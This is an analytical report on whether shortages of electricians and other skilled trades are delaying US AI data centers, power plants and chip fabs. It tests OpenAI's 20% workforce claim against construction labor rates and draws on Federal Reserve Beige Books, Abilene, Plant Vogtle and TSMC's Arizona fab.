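In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that the company's plans for the next five years would need about 20% of the people now working "in skilled trades such as specialized electricians and mechanics" (Lehane, 2025). He attributed the estimate to an analysis that OpenAI had commissioned, but didn't name its author, describe its method or link to it. He also asked for tax credits, faster permits and federal money for training, so OpenAI had a reason to present the need as large.

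The letter mentions nearly 7 GW of planned capacity at six sites and a commitment to reach 10 GW. At CSIS's rates, building 10 GW of data centers with their power plants and transmission takes about 110,000 person-years. The table shows the demand for electricians over five years under several assumptions.

| Assumption | Electrician person-years | Electricians at work in an average year | Share of US electricians |
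|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS's rate, data centers only | 9,000 | 1,800 | 0.2% |
| YazdanPanah's hours, with electricians doing half | 43,000 | 8,600 | 1.1% |
| All of CSIS's labor, power included, as if everyone were an electrician | 110,500 | 22,100 | 2.7% |
| 20% of all US electricians | 819,000 | 164,000 | 20% |

OpenAI's figure is about 90 times what CSIS's rate implies for the data centers. Part of the gap could come from confusing person-years with people. If OpenAI's analysts divided five years of labor by a single year's workforce, they would have made the share five times too large, but that would raise the 0.2% implied by CSIS's rate to only 1.1%. Even if we assume, unrealistically, that electricians do every job, the share would be 13.5%, still below OpenAI's figure.

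The 20% claim could be true of a much smaller pool than all the country's electricians. The 1,800 electricians in an average year are 20% of 9,000 people, and the 8,600 in the higher estimate are 20% of 43,000. Lehane wrote of "specialized" electricians, and perhaps only tens of thousands have experience with the high-voltage equipment in large data centers. If the analysis was about that group, its result is important, because higher pay can't expand the group quickly.

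The project would need a larger share of a regional workforce than of the national one. Texas has about 71,000 electricians, according to the Texas Tribune. If OpenAI built all 10 GW there, it would need 2.5% of them in an average year at CSIS's rate, or 12% at the higher rate, though the six sites are actually spread over four states.

At CSIS's rate, a fifth of US electricians could wire roughly 900 GW in five years, well over half the capacity of the American grid, so even if OpenAI planned to build well beyond 10 GW, that probably doesn't explain the 20% figure either. The same letter's call for the country to build 100 GW of new energy capacity a year comes closer to explaining it. At 6 person-years per megawatt, that would occupy 600,000 people, or 20% of a workforce of three million. However, Lehane tied the 20% to OpenAI's "own plans", and OpenAI was not proposing to build 100 GW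 a year itself.

The analysts may instead have estimated jobs from spending. OpenAI's 10 GW commitment has a budget of $500 billion. At 3,450 workers per $1 billion, this would support 345,000 jobs in each of five years, or 20% of a workforce of 1.7 million. That calculation would be badly wrong, because on Epoch AI's figures about two-thirds of the money buys servers and networks, and the rest also buys a lot of equipment. OpenAI hasn't published the analysis, so we can't tell whether the analysts did this. Until it does, estimates of how many workers AI needs shouldn't rely much on the 20% figure.

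The claim has also changed as people have repeated it. On the day of the letter, OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025) said the country would need 20% of its entire skilled trades workforce for data centers and energy infrastructure, although the estimate still came from an analysis of OpenAI's plans. Global Construction Review applied the 20% to the six sites alone, which total less than 7 GW.

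By March 2026 the estimate had changed from 20% of the existing workforce to 20% on top of it. Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026) paraphrased Lehane as saying that OpenAI would need "20% more tradespeople than exist today" to reach 10 GW by 2030. Using a fifth of today's workers means hiring them away from other projects, while needing 20% more means training a new worker for every five who now exist. In the same interview, Lehane said OpenAI had committed $1.5 million over five years to the building trades unions' training and recruitment program, a very small sum if the company expected to need that many new people.

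A month later, the Washington Post's *AI & Tech Brief* newsletter (2026) reported that OpenAI's expansion would employ 20% of the current skilled trades workforce, and warned that this left few workers for other technology companies with similar plans. At that rate, five companies of OpenAI's size would need the entire workforce. But at CSIS's rates, the five together would need about 1% of the country's electricians to build their data centers.

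## Are US data centers late because workers are missing?

Some American data centers have probably opened late for lack of electricians, but the public evidence for this is weak. It consists mainly of one anonymous contact in a Federal Reserve report, one news story that the company involved disputes, and general remarks from consultants. Much stronger evidence shows that builders are paying more for skilled workers and hiring them away from other employers, including homebuilders. Spending on data center construction has also kept growing fast, which would be hard to explain if a shortage of workers were stopping many projects.

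### Reported delays

The most direct report of a delay comes from the Federal Reserve's Beige Book, in which the 12 regional Reserve banks summarize what local businesses tell them. In July 2026, a contact in the Philadelphia district said that a shortage of electricians had delayed data center projects in the region (*Beige Book Report*, 2026). The report doesn't identify the contact or the projects, or give the length of the delays.

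Most contacts in the district had little trouble with labor supply. A couple said a lack of skilled workers was holding back manufacturing, but one retailer was building new stores faster, partly because labor was easy to get. Building stores also requires electricians, so the shortage may have been limited to people with data center experience or to one part of the district.

Axios' *AI buildout creates employment bottlenecks* reported that a shortage of electricians had delayed data centers in the Philadelphia district, but it did not mention that this came from one contact or that most other contacts could find workers.

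In September, the Federal Reserve's next *Beige Book Report* (2026) on Philadelphia described an adequate supply of candidates, though a few employers still struggled to fill skilled positions. It didn't mention delayed data centers. This is only weak evidence that the problem had passed, because the Fed doesn't survey a fixed or random sample of businesses and may not have spoken to the July contact again.

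The full September edition of *The Beige Book* (Federal Reserve, 2026) contains many complaints about scarce skilled workers but no other case of a data center delayed for lack of them. Construction firms in the Atlanta district were short of electricians. A builder in the Cleveland district was in "dire need of younger skilled labor". In the Kansas City district, businesses named labor as the main limit on their growth, and some had fewer workers than they wanted. A construction firm in Missouri blamed labor shortages and inflation for a slowdown in construction other than data centers.

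财联社's *美联储褐皮书* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the October Beige Book, reports that developers in the Dallas district still had difficulty finding qualified electricians and technicians for projects under construction. But it says new projects slowed because Texas had paused permits for data centers while it reviewed their effects on the grid and water supplies.

Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed some of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028, partly for lack of workers. This is more specific than anything in the Beige Book. Oracle replied that its projects were on schedule. The report and the reply could both be true if the two companies had agreed on later dates. Oracle also has investors and lenders to reassure, so its denial doesn't settle the matter.

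Even if Bloomberg was right about the dates, a general shortage of electricians probably could not account for a whole year's delay. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, a year's delay to a gigawatt data center would cost its owner roughly $7 billion, more than three times the cost of doubling every worker's pay. A delay that long suggests that the project needed specialists who were unavailable at any price, or that the equipment, power or financing was also late.

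Microsoft's $5 billion spending cut over late deliveries of data center capacity is better evidence that some data centers are late, but it doesn't show how much of the delay was due to labor.

Consultants, who earn money advising on construction delays, describe them as common but name no specific projects. ThinkSet's *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), an article in the magazine of the consulting firm BRG, argues that labor shortages are delaying projects and that disputes over who should pay for delays are becoming more frequent. The article also describes delays that start with the owner, because AI companies often change a data center's design during construction, for example when a new generation of chips needs different cooling. The contractor then has to redo some of the work, which takes longer when workers are scarce. In a dispute over the delay, the owner can blame the contractor's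 staffing, and the contractor can blame the design change.

### Wages and building costs

Pay offers more evidence of a worker shortage than the delay reports do, although it can't show that the shortage is slowing construction. A Maryland construction company gave its workers a 35% raise to keep them from leaving, according to the Federal Reserve's *Beige Book Report* (2026) on the Richmond district, which includes Virginia's data centers. Contacts there said companies from outside the area were pursuing data center work and competing for local labor. The report doesn't mention whether the Maryland company builds data centers or was losing workers to companies that do.

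A 35% raise is far above normal. Most employers in the Atlanta district were raising pay by 2 to 3% a year, and those in Philadelphia by 1 to 3%. In the Chicago district, raises were large for electricians and some other skilled trades but modest for everyone else. The New York Fed described wage pressure in construction as "acute". Nationally, the September Beige Book linked big raises mostly to skilled workers in construction and manufacturing. This pattern fits a shortage of particular skills rather than general inflation.

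But the pressure isn't the same everywhere. In September, builders in Minnesota and neighboring states said data centers were increasing demand for construction workers. A month later, construction firms there reported smaller annual raises than before, and many employers were having relative success in finding workers, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Beige Book Report* (2026).

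Pay raises in new union construction contracts held steady from 2023 to the autumn of 2025. *Union pay rises 4.7%; tariffs hit buyers, new studies show* (2025), a data digest from the Associated General Contractors, a trade association of construction companies, gives the average first-year increase in these contracts, including benefits. The average rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 4.7% in 2023, then stayed at 4.7% for two years. Regional averages in 2025 ranged from 4.4% in the Northeast to 5.6% in the Northwest.

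In Arrow's model, wages rise faster when demand grows faster, so a constant 4.7% gives no sign that data centers were making union labor as a whole scarcer. But the average could easily hide a shortage of electricians in a few places. It combines many trades, and union contracts usually last several years, so they are slow to reflect a boom. They also set hourly rates, while many data center builders attract workers with long overtime and daily living allowances. Someone who gets ten extra hours a week at time and a half earns 37.5% more with no change in the hourly rate.

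Building costs also suggest local pressure. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) found that building costs rose more than 7% in a year in markets such as Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas, compared with a national average of 3.9%. The contractor that raised pay by 35% is in Maryland, as is Baltimore.

The gap of about three percentage points could reflect quite a large difference in wages. If labor makes up a third of building costs and other costs rose at the national rate, labor costs in these cities would have risen about nine points faster than nationally. That is probably an overestimate. Oxford Economics, which sells construction forecasts, notes that builders' suppliers are mostly regional, and they can also charge more in a boom. The three cities are also an odd sample, because Pittsburgh is not one of the largest data center markets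 and Oxford Economics names Virginia and Texas as the main hubs.

In Northern Virginia, Texas and Arizona, contractors may now refuse to bid unless the owner agrees to pay more if labor or material prices rise above a set level, according to ThinkSet. These agreements make projects more expensive for AI companies, but they should also reduce delays, because a subcontractor that can pass on the cost of a raise can keep its electricians without losing money.

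### What contractors told the AGC

In the AGC's 2026 workforce survey, about 58% of responding construction companies nationwide said that data center projects had increased the competition for labor, and nearly half felt pressure to raise wages to attract or keep workers (Hansen 2026, *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms*, Atlanta Journal-Constitution).

A homebuilder whose electrician left for a data center would report "increased competition", and so would a data center contractor that had to outbid a rival for workers but finished on time. The 58% therefore measures how widely contractors feel the boom. It doesn't measure the share of projects that are late or jobs that are unfilled, and because it counts companies, it doesn't show how many workers each one lost.

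The AGC has an interest in the answer because it represents employers and, as ThinkSet notes, campaigns for a new visa program that would let them hire more foreign workers. Companies that are struggling to hire may also be more likely to fill in a survey about hiring. Still, 58% is high for an effect that comes from such a small part of the industry. Oxford Economics expects data centers to account for only 4.5% of US construction activity in 2030, even after several more years of growth.

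The state samples are too small to use. Georgia had become the busiest state for data center construction by the end of June, but only about six companies there responded. Around a third of them, or two companies, reported more competition from data centers.

The National Center for Construction Education and Research, which develops training for the trades, helped run the survey. Its president, Boyd Worsham, told Hansen that data center sites overwhelm even people with decades in the industry, and that employers were sending young people with no experience to the country's biggest projects. If so, some sites have filled their jobs but get less done per hour, which a count of vacancies would not show.

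### Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a clear example of how a large AI project can draw workers away from local builders. The campus, a project of OpenAI, Oracle and the data center developer Crusoe, covers 4 million square feet on the edge of the city. Scotty Wristen, who owns a small electrical company in Abilene, told the Texas Tribune that he pays $20 an hour, while the data center pays $35 plus overtime and a daily allowance. He lost five workers to it, some of whom had been with him for five or eight years.

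Gene Lantrip, the homebuilder whose electrical subcontractor lost two lead workers, said the data center paid double the local wage. Its hourly rate was only 75% higher, at $35 compared with $20, but overtime can explain the rest. An electrician who worked 40 hours a week at the local rate would earn $800. Working 50 hours at the data center, with time and a half for the extra ten, would bring in $1,925.

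A single large data center project could need more electricians than Abilene has. If Texas's 71,000 electricians were spread evenly among its roughly 31 million people, Abilene, with about 130,000 residents, would have about 300. ThinkSet puts the peak crew of a large data center project at 1,500 to 3,000. CSIS estimates that electricians do 18% of the work, which implies 270 to 540 electricians at the peak, or between 90% and 180% of the city's supply. Most of the crew would have to come from elsewhere, and the developer would have good reason to pay the remaining local electricians whatever they asked.

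Lantrip said that houses were taking two months longer to build than before the data center came. Abilene has fewer electricians available to wire houses, but it needs more housing for the people who moved there to build the campus and for those arriving because of an expansion at the local Air Force base.

Wristen now hires teenagers straight out of high school as apprentices. He described the first four or five months with each one as "hell", because their mistakes waste time and money. Dozens of students had visited his job sites with their teachers, but none came back for a job. If the new apprentices stay in the trade, the city will have more electricians than before. But small firms like Wristen's pay for the training, and the data center can then hire the people they train.

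None of this implies that the campus itself was short of electricians. In April 2026, Lantrip understood that its owners were aiming to finish construction by the end of the year, and neither he nor Wristen described work there as held up by a lack of people. The owners could also have offered much more than $35 an hour if a shortage of ordinary electricians had been delaying the campus by months. That wage is high for Abilene, but union journeymen near Washington, the busiest data center market, earn about $59.50 an hour.

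Axios reported in July that oilfield service companies in Texas and the rest of the Dallas Fed's district were also losing skilled workers to AI and power projects. These workers are used to heavy industrial sites, shift work and living away from home, so data center builders may find them easier to use than electricians who have only wired houses.

### Builders with too little to do

While data center builders compete for electricians, much of the rest of the construction industry is short of work. According to the September Beige Book, one contact told the Chicago Fed that "without data centers, construction would be in a recession." Some homebuilders in the Kansas City district had cut their construction crews because few buyers were coming to look at houses. Contractors in the San Francisco district were bidding more aggressively for work, and in the Mountain West each project was attracting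 more bids.

Construction slumped further in the autumn. Activity declined nationally, and housing markets weakened in nine of the 12 Fed districts, according to economyxAI's *November 2026* (2026), a summary of that month's Beige Book. Mortgage rates had passed 7% in Texas. *Construction’s latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work* (Obando, 2026) found contractors gloomy about high costs and slow demand outside data centers. *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (Obando, 2026) reported that spending on data centers jumped again that month while spending on factories fell. Ken Simonson, the AGC's chief economist, told Obando that other projects were "being held back".

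This slack should make it easier to staff data centers. ThinkSet quotes an average of about 481,000 unemployed construction workers in 2025. At the current pace of building, data centers employ between 35,000 and 73,000 people on site, depending on whether CSIS's or YazdanPanah's labor rate is right. Even at the higher rate, there were more than six unemployed construction workers for every person building a data center.

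But most of the unemployed could not do the jobs that are hard to fill. Many are laborers, carpenters or roofers, and some are only between projects. ThinkSet lists the hardest positions to fill as superintendents, commissioning managers, and the coordinators who fit mechanical and electrical work together. This mismatch is why businesses in the Kansas City district could call labor their main constraint while homebuilders there were cutting crews.

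The housing slump also makes it hard to tell how much other construction data centers have displaced. If a developer cancels an apartment block because of interest rates and an electrician then goes to a data center instead, the data center has not displaced the apartments. In Abilene, by contrast, the builder had customers but lost the workers. The Fed's reports include both kinds of case. In October, Chicago contacts said that large projects were crowding others out of construction capacity, but contacts in most districts attributed weak building to borrowing costs, high prices or cautious buyers. Displacement is probably real in cities close to a large campus but small nationally, since data centers use only about 1 to 4% of the country's electricians.

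### Other reasons for lateness

Several other causes of delay, including equipment shortages, have evidence at least as good as that for missing workers. In *Fed's Beige Book tells inflation story*, Brown (2026) reported that an electrical distributor had told the Chicago Fed about technology companies trying to buy its entire available stock. The distributor's suppliers resisted because they had commitments to other customers. The technology companies presumably expected equipment shortages to delay their projects.

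Local and state politics are another cause. Besides the pause in Texas, contacts around Washington worried in September that moratoriums on data centers would slow construction there. A moratorium mostly stops projects that haven't started, so it will reduce openings in later years more than it delays buildings already under construction. It could also free up some electricians for projects that already have their permits.

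Judging roughly from building times, the wait for grid power was probably a bigger constraint than labor. In Epoch AI's satellite-based records, data centers with their own power plants started operating in about half the time of those that relied on the grid, even though building the plants takes additional workers. If labor had been the main constraint, the sites with their own plants should have been slower.

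Developers who build their own power plants are likely to be in the greatest hurry and may also pay more for crews, which could skew that comparison. The advantage may also be shrinking. Energy companies told the Kansas City Fed in September that on-site generation was lengthening projects because equipment manufacturers were reaching capacity. Satellite images can date the stages of construction but can't show why work at a site has stopped.

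The 73% rise in spending over the past year is the best evidence that a shortage of workers has not stopped the buildout. Some of that rise was inflation, but if costs rose 7%, as in Oxford Economics' expensive cities, builders still completed about 60% more work than a year earlier. If data center costs rose 20%, they completed about 44% more. They must have found many more workers, gotten more work out of the ones they had, or both. A fixed supply of labor was therefore not holding the industry back, though it might have grown faster with more electricians.

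National spending figures could still fail to show delays at the very end of projects. Nearly all the money for a building has been spent by the time the commissioning team arrives, so a data center that waits three months for a few engineers to test its power system looks almost the same in the Census figures as one that opens on time. The Fed's contacts might miss such a delay too, because there are too few of these engineers for their pay to affect the average in any district. If missing workers are delaying compute on a large scale and this has gone unnoticed, the delays are most likely in commissioning.

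## Are there enough workers to build the power plants and lines?

The United States can probably find enough workers for most of the gas, solar and battery plants it will build by 2030, because waiting for turbines and grid connections takes longer than assembling a crew. Lineworkers are harder to find quickly, and a large reactor program would need many of the same trades as data centers. The most quoted estimate, of half a million extra power workers, doesn't measure a shortage and includes workers needed to supply power for many uses besides AI.

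### Crews for each kind of project

A large gas plant typically takes two and a half to three years to build, with several hundred workers on site and up to about 1,000 at the peak. Ironworkers put up the steel, boilermakers install the boilers, millwrights align the turbines, and pipefitters, welders and electricians connect the equipment.

On a solar and battery site, equipment operators and laborers drive posts and mount panels, and electricians do the wiring. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that permitting and building such a site takes two years. Renewables take over 2.5 times as much labor as fossil fuels, counting manufacturing and maintenance, according to Goldman Sachs, but the construction work requires relatively little training.

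To build a transmission line, crews clear the route, pour foundations and raise towers, and then lineworkers string the cable. Each stretch takes months, usually after years of permitting. Transmission and distribution specialists need three to four years of training, according to a Goldman Sachs paper described in *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can't be vibe-coded away* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Building a nuclear plant requires thousands of people for most of a decade, including welders and electricians who can work to nuclear standards.

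Electricians, pipefitters and welders can move between data centers and most power projects. Boilermakers have little to do in a data center, and lineworkers are needed mainly for its grid connection.

Deloitte, the consulting firm, studied job postings by US power companies and data center developers from 2023 to 2025 in 39 occupations, which it grouped into computer specialists, engineers, technicians, plant operators and line workers. More than a third of new postings were for workers that both industries wanted. Postings for these occupations rose 64% at data centers and 20% at power companies, compared with 4% in the whole economy. Data centers' postings for electrical technicians rose more than 180%.

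These groups are mostly people who design and run facilities. Contractors hire most of the electricians and pipefitters who build those facilities, so the study provides little evidence about competition for construction crews. Deloitte also gives percentages but not the number of postings, so the nearly tenfold rise in power companies' postings for nuclear plant operators could have started from a very small number.

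### Half a million power workers

Goldman Sachs based its estimate of 510,000 extra US workers on 300 GW of new generating capacity by 2030. It expects manufacturing, building and running the plants to take about 300,000 people, and transmission and grid connections another 207,000. It assumed that power demand would grow 2.5% a year, with data centers contributing 1 percentage point. If the jobs are divided in proportion to demand growth, data centers account for about 200,000 of them. Their share is probably higher now, because data center construction has grown quickly since July 2025, the date EnergyNow (2026) gives for the estimate.

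The more useful part of the estimate compares the number of grid workers needed with the number in training. Including replacements for retirees, Goldman Sachs expects the grid to need 386,000 new workers, or about 65,000 a year. It counts 45,000 energy apprenticeships in 2024. If 45,000 people start each year, the shortfall over six years is about 116,000, far below half a million. But Goldman Sachs calls these apprenticeships "active", which could mean everyone enrolled at the time. Programs last three to four years, so in that case only 11,000 to 15,000 people would finish each year, and the shortfall would be around 300,000.

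The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects much less hiring than Goldman Sachs does. It projects that lineworker jobs will grow 7% from 2024 to 2034, with about 10,700 openings a year, according to Shale Magazine. Over six years, that comes to about 64,000 openings, a sixth of Goldman Sachs's 386,000. Goldman Sachs must be including many other grid occupations, expecting far more construction, or both.

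The estimate has also grown as it has been repeated. Lichtenberg reports, in an article mostly about the United States, that Goldman Sachs's alternative investments arm put the need at 760,000 power and grid workers. That is exactly the sum of Goldman Sachs's estimates of 510,000 for the United States and 250,000 for Europe. The investment arm was arguing that investors had neglected power and grid companies, so it had a reason to stress how scarce their workers are. *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (Burleigh, 2026) attributed a similar US figure to a "recent report" by Goldman Sachs in August, but the figure is probably the 2025 estimate again.

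EnergyNow cites a projection that 41% of construction workers will retire by 2031, but it also reports that nearly one in five electricians is 55 or older. The 41% figure is too high for the next five years unless electricians are much younger than other construction workers or many people retire in their forties. Goldman Sachs cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of utility workers had less than ten years' experience. Much of the older generation may therefore have left already, and utilities may now lack experience more than they lack staff.

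The International Energy Agency (IEA) surveyed more than 700 energy companies, unions and educators worldwide for its 2025 employment report. More than half reported critical hiring difficulties. For every young person entering the field, 1.4 grid workers and 1.7 nuclear workers are nearing retirement, compared with 1.2 workers in the economy as a whole. The IEA expects two-thirds of the energy workers hired by 2035 to replace retirees.

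Wage growth suggests a less severe shortage. The IEA found that wages rose 3.2% in nuclear power in 2025 but only 0.8% in renewables. These are worldwide averages, so they could hide large raises for American lineworkers, but companies desperate for solar workers would normally raise pay by more than 0.8%.

### Turbines, permits and the price of a gas plant

A company that orders a gas turbine now may wait four to seven years for it, according to Newkirk and colleagues. Large transformers, circuit breakers and grid connections can also take years. Someone who starts a four- to five-year electrician's apprenticeship today could be a journeyman before a turbine ordered today arrives, although few contractors will hire apprentices for a job that is years off. Labor shortages are more likely to delay plants whose owners ordered turbines years ago and need crews now.

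Goldman Sachs cites a 2024 survey by the contractors' association AGC in which worker shortages were the largest source of project delays. The survey covered construction in general, so probably few respondents had projects delayed by a wait for gas turbines.

Labor also explains little of the recent rise in the cost of gas plants. John Ketchum, chief executive of the power company NextEra Energy, said in 2025 that a plant like one the company had built in 2022 for $785 per kilowatt would now cost $2,400 per kilowatt. NextEra is a leading developer of wind and solar power, so it benefits when gas looks expensive, but other developers have reported large increases too.

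Suppose a 1,000 MW gas plant employs an average of 500 people for two and a half years, at the $120,000 a year that a union electrician earns near Washington. Their pay comes to $150 per kilowatt. Doubling wages would add $150, less than a tenth of the increase Ketchum described. If the crews also took twice as many hours, the added labor cost would be $450, a little over a quarter of the increase. Most of it must therefore come from equipment, financing, and what contractors charge for overhead, profit and risk. The example uses only 1.25 person-years per megawatt, so CSIS's average of 6 for all power plants is probably much too high for gas.

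Equipment delays could change which workers AI companies need. Newkirk and colleagues modeled the cost of powering an AI data center at locations across the United States, including the value of the computing lost while it waits for power. An off-grid, direct-current system of solar panels and batteries was the cheapest option in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas plants could be built faster. A developer who chose this system would not need a turbine crew or a long transmission line. The site would need many more people to install panels, but most could learn the job quickly.

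### Vogtle

The two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia are the best-documented recent case of a US power project struggling with labor. Their owners expected them to open in 2016 and 2017, but they opened in 2023 and 2024. *Nuclear Power is Back*, by votecheditor, cites figures from the contractor Bechtel showing that construction took roughly 70 million work hours and employed more than 9,000 craft workers at its peak.

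That is 35,000 person-years for about 2,200 MW, or 16 per megawatt. The real total may be higher, because Bechtel took over construction in 2017 and its figure may leave out earlier work. In the first half of 2016 alone, Vogtle's contractors worked 6.9 million hours, according to the construction magazine ENR.

Adding workers did little to speed up the Georgia nuclear project. Fluor, the contractor that took over in January 2016, added about 1,300 craft workers within months, for a total of more than 6,000. Georgia's official monitors testified that production had not increased, because each worker was getting less done, ENR reported. The contractors had planned to be completing 2.3% of the project a month by the end of 2016, but they averaged 0.7% from July to December, according to ENR's *Plan to Accelerate Georgia Nuclear Power Project Failed Badly*. In 2017, a monitor told regulators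 that idle time, late starts and early quits remained high, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

In 2018 the monitors also estimated that Bechtel needed about 400 more electricians and 700 more pipefitters at the site to meet an accelerated schedule, according to ENR's *Plant Vogtle Needs Hundreds More Craft Workers to Meet Schedule*. The monitors doubted that Bechtel could meet that schedule, and a slower, more realistic one would have required fewer people at once.

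Keeping workers on site was difficult too. The chief executive of Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power, said more electricians, engineers and supervisors were leaving than he had hoped, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Vogtle Units 3 and 4 Costs Rise Again*. *Direct Testimony of Timothy Chitester, Mark Gentry, and Kimberly Reome* reports that absenteeism was 11 to 14% in the spring of 2019, before the pandemic, and peaked at 22 to 30% a year later. With about 7,000 workers, the 2019 rate meant that 770 to 980 were missing on an ordinary day, almost as many as the extra workers the monitors had called for.

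Those who did come to work fell far behind the plan. Don Grace, an engineer who monitored the project for the regulator's staff, calculated that crews on the first reactor had spent 2.3 million hours on work that should have taken 1.5 million (*Direct Testimony of Don Grace*, 2019). Electrical work was furthest behind and was falling behind by another 25,000 planned hours a week, equal to the full-time work of about 625 electricians. Part of the gap arose because the plan assumed crews would work much faster than they ever had. Grace thought that adding workers would help only up to a point.

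About six months later, Grace (2020), in *Direct Testimony of Don Grace*, wrote that a main cause of the low productivity was managers' decision to save time by testing systems before crews finished building them. Electricians would pull a single cable so that engineers could test one component, and sometimes damaged that cable later when they pulled the rest. Grace also found that work on the first reactor sped up in early 2020 while work on the second slowed down, most likely because managers had moved workers from the second to the first.

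Many electricians, supervisors and inspectors also lacked training in the nuclear rules for separating cables, so crews had to redo a lot of wiring. Chitester and colleagues found that craft workers on the first reactor spent more than half their hours from September 2021 to September 2022 on rework or newly discovered tasks. Electricians who spend half their time this way make only half the planned progress, so managers may conclude that they need twice as many electricians.

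Accounts differ on how much of the overrun was due to labor. Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), written for the regulator's staff, attributed about $1.7 billion of a $4 billion overrun to delay and $2.3 billion to inefficient work and rework. It found management responsible for nearly all of this. Managers wanted to keep 13 weeks of prepared tasks ready for the crews but never had more than three to six weeks' worth. They kept hiring anyway, which left workers idle.

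Chitester and colleagues, whom Georgia Power hired, started from a lower 2017 estimate and explained $6.1 billion of cost growth. They attributed $1.6 billion to delay and $1.3 billion to low productivity, which they blamed on a shortage of skilled labor, crowded work areas and the pandemic, among other things. A category that included living allowances, wage incentives and taxes accounted for another $606 million, or 10% of the growth.

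Georgia Power had a reason to blame circumstances outside its control, because it wanted regulators to accept its spending as prudent. The monitors worked for staff who were challenging that spending. Neither side estimated the cost of the worker shortage itself. The monitors' account better explains why adding workers so often failed to help, but they agreed that qualified workers were hard to attract. Most likely, the project lacked experienced people, and bad planning made it need many more of them.

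### Keeping reactor crews together

Vogtle's second reactor had fewer electrical and piping defects than the first, and crews installed its pipes and wiring more efficiently. China offers stronger evidence that experience matters. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that China's first AP1000 reactors took almost as long to build as Vogtle's, but the next series reached construction milestones in 48% less time on average. Better designs and suppliers probably helped, along with more practiced crews.

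*Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2024) says that American utilities valued the workforce Vogtle had trained. But those workers take other jobs if no new reactor follows, and data centers now offer plenty. The US government wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030. With crews the size of Vogtle's, they would need about 45,000 craft workers if all ten reached peak staffing at once. That is slightly more than the 35,000 to 43,000 people now building data centers, an estimate based on CSIS's rate. Spangler and colleagues expect the next pair of reactors to take about seven years, so the program would compete for electricians long before it supplied any power to AI.

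South Korea has kept its reactor builders busy with new plants at home and four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, the last of which opened in 2024. Japan has not opened a new reactor since 2009, although restarts and safety upgrades have given some of its nuclear workers practice. Taiwan mothballed its newest nuclear plant before it opened and shut down its last reactor in 2025. If Japan or Taiwan decided to build reactors for the chip industry, they would probably have to retrain much of the workforce, as Georgia did.

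An aging workforce is also a problem for power companies in the region. Across advanced economies, including Japan and South Korea, the IEA counts 2.4 energy workers near retirement for every one under 25. But South Korea's best-known grid delay came mainly from local opposition and slow permits, not a shortage of lineworkers. The state-controlled utility KEPCO took 21 years to complete a transmission line to the area around Asan, which has large display and chip factories. It finished in 2025, more than 12 years late.

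## Did missing skills delay chip fabs in the United States?

A shortage of experienced equipment installers probably delayed TSMC's first fab in Arizona, though by months rather than years. Much longer delays at Intel's site in Ohio and Samsung's in Texas came mainly from weak demand and tight finances. Two widely quoted forecasts of a coming shortage of American chip workers, one of 67,000 and the other of 157,000, cover the people who will design chips and run fabs, not those who build the fabs. Both forecasts largely leave out hiring from other industries.

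### TSMC's first Arizona fab

TSMC began building in Phoenix in April 2021 and planned to start mass production in early 2024. By February 2022 the project was three to six months behind schedule because of labor shortages, COVID-19 and licensing problems, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Construction Dive cites.

The first chipmaking machines arrived in December 2022. In July 2023, TSMC postponed production to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that the company was entering a critical phase of equipment installation and didn't have enough workers with the specialized skills for it. TSMC sent several hundred more workers from Taiwan, who Liu said would stay briefly and train local workers.

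TSMC said it lacked people who could install its machines to the standard of an advanced fab, a much narrower complaint than a general lack of construction workers. According to the company, more than 10,000 construction workers had already helped to build the site by the end of 2022. The claim is plausible because few people have these installation skills, and higher pay can't quickly increase their number.

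The delay was shorter than TSMC had announced. The fab has made chips in high volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), so it opened less than a year after the original date. Since the project was already behind in February 2022, the shortage of installers may account for only about half of the delay.

TSMC also had reasons to blame the delay on a lack of skills. It wanted to bring in Taiwanese workers and was seeking US subsidies, and a skills shortage reflected better on the company than bad planning would have. Chip demand was weak in 2023 and TSMC's sales fell, so opening late cost it less than usual. A company in a greater hurry might have flown in more installers sooner.

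### The union's reply

Aaron Butler, head of the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, called TSMC's explanation offensive and inaccurate. Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers* summarizes his newspaper column. The council represents more than 15,000 union construction workers, and Butler wrote that they had filled all the labor hours TSMC requested. He said TSMC had never named the skills they supposedly lacked, and concluded that it wanted an excuse to bring in foreign workers it could pay less.

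Labor hours are a poor measure of skill, though. A union can fill a contractor's request for 500 pipefitters even if few of them have connected an advanced chipmaking machine.

Butler's better argument was that Arizona workers had been building and equipping Intel's fabs for 40 years, so the state had people who could do this work. But Intel was then building two more fabs in nearby Chandler, and many of the most experienced installers may have been busy there. TSMC's machines and layouts would also have been new to people who knew Intel's.

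Cheaper labor seems unlikely to have been TSMC's main motive for bringing in workers from Taiwan. If it brought in 500 people and each cost $50,000 a year less than an American, it would save $25 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $40 billion it then planned to spend on two fabs. A one-month delay to a $20 billion fab would cost about $83 million in interest alone, at 5% a year. TSMC may have preferred Taiwanese crews because they knew its designs and were used to its working hours.

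TSMC and the council reached an agreement in December 2023. The council promised to recruit enough skilled workers for TSMC's contractors, and TSMC promised to help develop union training programs and to share safety records, Construction Dive reported. TSMC also agreed to focus on hiring locally but kept the right to use foreign workers with specialized experience. The two sides would meet every quarter and use one meeting a year to forecast how many workers the project needed. The agreement included these forecasts, so part of the earlier problem may have been that the union got too little notice.

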